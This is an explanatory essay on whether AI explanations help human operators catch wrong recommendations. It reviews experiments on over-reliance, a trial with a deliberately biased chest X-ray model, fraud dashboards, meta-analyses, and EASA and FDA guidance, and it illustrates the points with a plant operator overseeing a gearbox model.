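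In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consulted on its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER argued in its reply that explainability should be distinguished from "reconstructibility", its term for an institution's ability to recover the chain from data and model to decision, including who oversaw the decision and who was accountable for it.

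The distinction is useful even though it comes from a single respondent. A bank could have an accurate row of Shapley values for a refused loan and still be unable to determine which version of the model was running that day, or whether an employee changed the result. It could also have a complete record of a decision that nobody can explain.

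## How operators use explanations

An operator usually sees a single row of the contribution matrix and has to accept the model's recommendation or override it, whereas an auditor can sort the whole matrix and rerun the model. An employee reviewing a refused loan, for example, probably has only a few minutes to decide. An explanation helps with that decision if it lets the operator recognise the cases in which the model is wrong.

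### Appropriate reliance and over-reliance

Over-reliance usually means accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). Under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Suppose a day-shift operator and a night-shift operator at the plant each receive 100 recommendations from the model to stop a gearbox or keep it running. For each operator, 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong.

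| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the model | appropriate reliance (day 76, night 64) | over-reliance (day 4, night 16) |
| Operator overrides the model | under-reliance (day 4, night 16) | appropriate reliance (day 16, night 4) |

Both operators follow the model 80 times, so they would score the same on a measure of average trust. But the day operator makes 92 correct decisions and the night operator makes 68. Following every recommendation would produce 80 correct decisions, so an explanation that persuaded both operators to do so would improve the night operator's results and worsen the day operator's.

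The table weights all mistakes equally, but a plant would not. If a missed failure costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary stop, stopping is cheaper whenever the chance of failure, p, satisfies 50p > 1 − p, or p above about 2%. A slight doubt is then enough to justify overriding "keep running", but an operator should override "stop" only when almost certain that the equipment won't fail. If the display shows explanations only with alarms, the operator has no explanation to examine when the model misses a failure, which is the more expensive mistake.

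### Explanations and wrong advice

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than the people it helped. In one experiment on the risk of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen), people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them spot its mistakes.

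Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Some participants worked without the AI. The rest saw its recommendation and confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words chosen by LIME, while for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a researcher. Participants who did better than the AI alone earned a bonus.

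On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer generally raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal's team suggests that most people could have judged those reviews correctly on their own, so they noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If that is right, explanations are safest when the operator is competent to decide without the AI.

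The researchers also tried an adaptive display, which showed arguments for two answers when the AI's confidence was low and for one when it was high. Participants agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer, so a gearbox operator who distrusts an alarm needs a second source of information, such as a handheld vibration meter.

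Participants still liked the better explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a recommendation and its confidence. A plant that chose a display by asking its operators which one they found useful could easily buy one that didn't improve their decisions.

### Clinicians and a biased model

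*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause.

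The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For six other patients, they also saw a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

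| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, the clinicians who saw heatmaps did slightly better, although the two confidence intervals overlap substantially. With the biased model, heatmaps were associated with a improvement of 2.3 points that was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3 points lost to the bias.

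The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps clearly highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know models could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for. Jabbour's team also suggested that images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would probably be harder to overlook than a coloured patch on a collarbone, but the trial did not test one.

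Specialists do not necessarily gain more from such maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map made with SmoothGrad. The further gain from the map was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the explanation helped.

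### LIME and ExMatrix in front of clinicians

Both of these experiments used highlighted images. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* describes how clinicians reacted to displays closer to a contribution matrix and a rule matrix. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists to examine models that predict heart attack risk. The models used 22 features, such as age and smoking, from 10,000 synthetic patient records.

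The clinicians found LIME's bar charts, which had one bar for each feature, hard to interpret, although the data scientists thought they were simple. The clinicians wanted to know how a patient's conditions combined to make the risk high or low, and working this out from separate bars would take too long on a busy ward.

The group also saw ExMatrix's view of the smallest changes that would alter a random forest's prediction. The original version showed a path for every tree, and the group found it overwhelming. The researchers then combined the changes from all the trees into one bar per feature. Clinicians found this version easier to read but still too slow. Some bars also showed impossible changes, such as making the patient younger or removing an illness from the medical history.

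Eight clinicians outside the group then took part in a pilot study with ten patients. They diagnosed each patient, saw a neural network's prediction with its confidence and explanations, and could then change their diagnosis. Before they saw the network's predictions, the clinicians' majority diagnosis was correct for six patients and the network's prediction was correct for eight. The majority and the network disagreed about six patients, and the clinicians switched to the network's answer for five of them.

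The network was right in only four of the six disagreements, so at least one of the five moves must have been towards a wrong answer. The researchers report one such move, apparently concerning a high-risk patient whom the network had rated low-risk. If that was the only one, the majority ended up right about nine patients, one more than the network. This is a good result for clinicians working with AI, but the mistake was of the most dangerous kind. Regulators in the group saw it as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

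The pilot's gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, no clinicians saw the prediction without explanations, so either the prediction or the explanations could have changed their minds. Second, the network's warnings were more reliable in the pilot than usual, with four of five high-risk predictions correct, compared with only 43% in the researchers' wider tests. A clinician who learned from the pilot's ten cases to trust a warning would be wrong more often than not with ordinary patients.

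### Dashboards for a fraud team

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) gives an early example of how experienced staff treat explanations of their own cases. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk built two dashboards for fraud investigators at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model to find fraud among about 40,000 sick-leave policies, only 129 of which were labelled as fraud. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, and investigators saw only its score.

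One dashboard listed the features of a single policy with their contributions, much like a row of a contribution matrix. Each feature also had a curve showing how the score would change if that feature changed. The other dashboard showed a few rules extracted from the forest around that policy, with a measure of how faithful they were to the model. Five fraud experts tried both dashboards and were very positive. They preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. They liked the curves less because the model relied on combinations of features, which left most of the curves almost flat.

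The three explanation methods disagreed about which features were important. This didn't bother the experts or the company's data scientists, who trusted the explanations even when the researchers pushed them to raise doubts. The experts also mistook the explanations for the causes of fraud.

Some rules were misleading because of how the database recorded missing values. When the length of an illness was missing, the database contained a placeholder such as 9999, so the dashboard could produce a rule that pointed to fraud if an illness had lasted less than 50 years. The rule accurately described the model, but it only separated real values from placeholders. An investigator who didn't know about the placeholders would have struggled to make sense of it.

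Collaris and colleagues conclude that the dashboards greatly speed up case filtering, but they report no measurements of time or accuracy. Their evidence that people accept contradictory explanations is more useful, even though it comes from only five experts, because those experts were examining the kind of case they handle at work.

### Tasks and displays that produced gains

Other experiments have found clearer benefits. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants screened for strep throat more accurately when an algorithm's advice came with explanations. But the algorithm was a mock-up, and the researchers included only cases in which its advice was correct, so the study covers only the left column of the four-cell table. The study is good evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance, which also harms patients,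 but it doesn't show whether participants would have rejected bad advice.

The type of explanation can affect how well people understand an AI system. The systematic review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three types of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Those who saw counterfactual images understood the system better and were more satisfied. They also trusted it more, which is a benefit only if the system was reliable. None of the participants were medical experts, so the result may not carry over to radiologists.

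The most useful additions to a language model's answer may be those an operator can check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. At the plant, a recommendation could link to the vibration reading and to the manual page that gives the limit. If the explanation contained a contradiction, such as a reading of 4 exceeding a limit of 5, the operator would have a concrete reason to object.

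Warnings have had less consistent effects. The same paper describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more correct advice. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly rejecting its advice.

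A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), reports results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, the two columns of the four-cell table. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore came from cases in which the AI was right, and the researchers warn against reading it as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A supplier could truthfully report only the overall gain, but a safety manager would also want to know that participants still accepted about 60% of the wrong recommendations.

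### Results across many experiments

A single experiment's result may depend on an unusual task or display, so averages across many experiments are useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare tasks that are scored differently.

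People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This shortfall was g = −0.27 for tasks that required a choice between fixed options, such as "stop" or "keep running". Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so overriding the AI lowered accuracy by four points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

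An operator overseeing a very accurate model may make more mistakes than the model does, which suggests limiting overrides to situations in which the operator knows something the model doesn't. A plant may still need an operator who can recognise a broken sensor or a rare but catastrophic mistake, because average accuracy gives such events little weight.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, people gained significantly more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002).

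That is the most favourable finding for explanations in a large body of research, but it has several weaknesses. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without them. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Finally, the comparison is with people working alone, so the gain could have come from participants more often following a model that was better than they were, as in the experiments Bansal's team criticised.

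The 2026 analysis also found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results like those on beer reviews may underestimate what trained staff can gain. By both measures, results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. At the plant, the model could monitor the sensors while the operator inspected the machine, instead of both assessing the same readings.

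### What aviation and medical regulators ask for

Regulators in aviation and medicine have nevertheless given explanations an important role. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls explainability one of the foundations of trustworthy AI, alongside learning assurance and ethics-based assessment. The paper's table of contents lists EASA's concept of explainability separately from "human-AI teaming". The experiments support this separation, because a readable explanation doesn't ensure that a person and a system will work well together.

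EASA sorts applications by how much the system does. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems cooperate with one. A third issue of its guidance, released for comment, adds level 3, advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent during the operation. When nobody is watching a system, nobody can use an explanation to override it in flight, so explanations mainly help engineers and accident investigators.

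EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

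EASA's terms of reference tie this work to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. Under those requirements, people should be able to interpret a system's output, but suppliers don't have to show that an explanation is faithful. If aviation suppliers are to provide that evidence, EASA will have to require it in its own rules on how to comply.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning, according to the University of Michigan. Jabbour's trial tested whether such transparency protects against a biased model, and found that image heatmaps gave no significant protection.

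Unlike the clinicians, the regulators in the MHRA's group took little interest in explanations of single cases, except to ensure that clinicians could use them safely. They wanted global explanations that showed which features most influenced each model, and they preferred simpler models where performance was comparable. Age was the most important feature for the random forest, but a history of angina or heart attack was the most important for the other two models, a difference the regulators could investigate.

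*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* recommends that clinicians check whether a model's top features make medical sense. This can expose a bad model, but a false explanation would also pass if it listed plausible features such as age and angina. The paper also encourages using explanations to teach junior doctors, especially once the explanations have been validated against clinical outcomes. An explanation that matches outcomes may still misdescribe the model, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave about expert answers. NIST's principle of explanation accuracy calls for faithfulness more directly, but it isn't binding.

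### Whether an explanation makes oversight effective

An explanation can prevent a wrong decision only if it is faithful and exposes the error, and the operator reads it in time, understands it and acts on it. If each of these five conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%.

Operators can't easily check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Achmea's investigators didn't question any of the three sets of explanations they saw, even though the sets disagreed. Someone else has to test this before the system goes into service, and the operator's display should include the result, as the rule dashboard did. Even then, some rows may be misleading, and the operator won't know which ones.

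Operators' understanding is easier to improve. Most clinicians in Jabbour's trial didn't know that a model could be systematically biased, and an hour of training could change that. Training should include explanations of wrong predictions, since operators who have seen only good examples won't know what a bad one looks like. It should also teach them not to misread the display, especially by assuming that a feature that contributed to the prediction caused the outcome.

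Operators do not have time to use some displays. Clinicians in the MHRA's group considered even the simplified charts too slow, and they were judging them in a workshop, without the pressure of treating patients. Participants in Bansal's experiments took about 17 seconds over a review and a minute over a logic question, without interruptions or risk to anyone's life. A plant should therefore time its operators with a realistic number of alarms. If they have 30 seconds and the explanation takes 40 to read, it may be better to show only the model's confidence and the two most important readings.

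Explanations can expose some kinds of error but not others. The heatmaps of the model that relied on age contained a visible clue. However, the neural network for heart attacks wrongly rated one patient as high-risk with 97% confidence. According to LIME, the factors behind this rating included the patient's age, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a previous stroke. These all make medical sense, so a clinician who examined the explanation carefully would have become more confident in a wrong prediction. Similarly, if a faulty sensor reports high vibration in a healthy gearbox, a faithful row will attribute the score to vibration, and the operator can discover the mistake only by checking the machine.

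The operator must then decide whether to act. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode fewer than half of the wrong recommendations. Operators may also hesitate for practical reasons, for instance if an override requires a written justification but following the model doesn't. One remedy is cognitive forcing, which *Show me the evidence* groups with other methods that make people weigh the evidence themselves. For example, the operator might have to record a judgement before seeing the model's. Clinicians in the MHRA pilot did this and still changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one at least once, so it doesn't always work.

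A plant can measure the combined effect of all five steps by testing operators on deliberate mistakes in a simulator. Trainers could mix at least 30 wrong recommendations with a larger number of correct ones, show explanations to half of the operators, and fill in the four-cell table for each group. If an operator overrode 18 of 30 wrong recommendations, their true override rate could still be anywhere between about 42% and 75%, so the plant would have to combine results from many operators before deciding that a display worked. The mistakes should include misleading explanations, shortcuts and faulty sensors, because an operator who catches one kind may miss the others.
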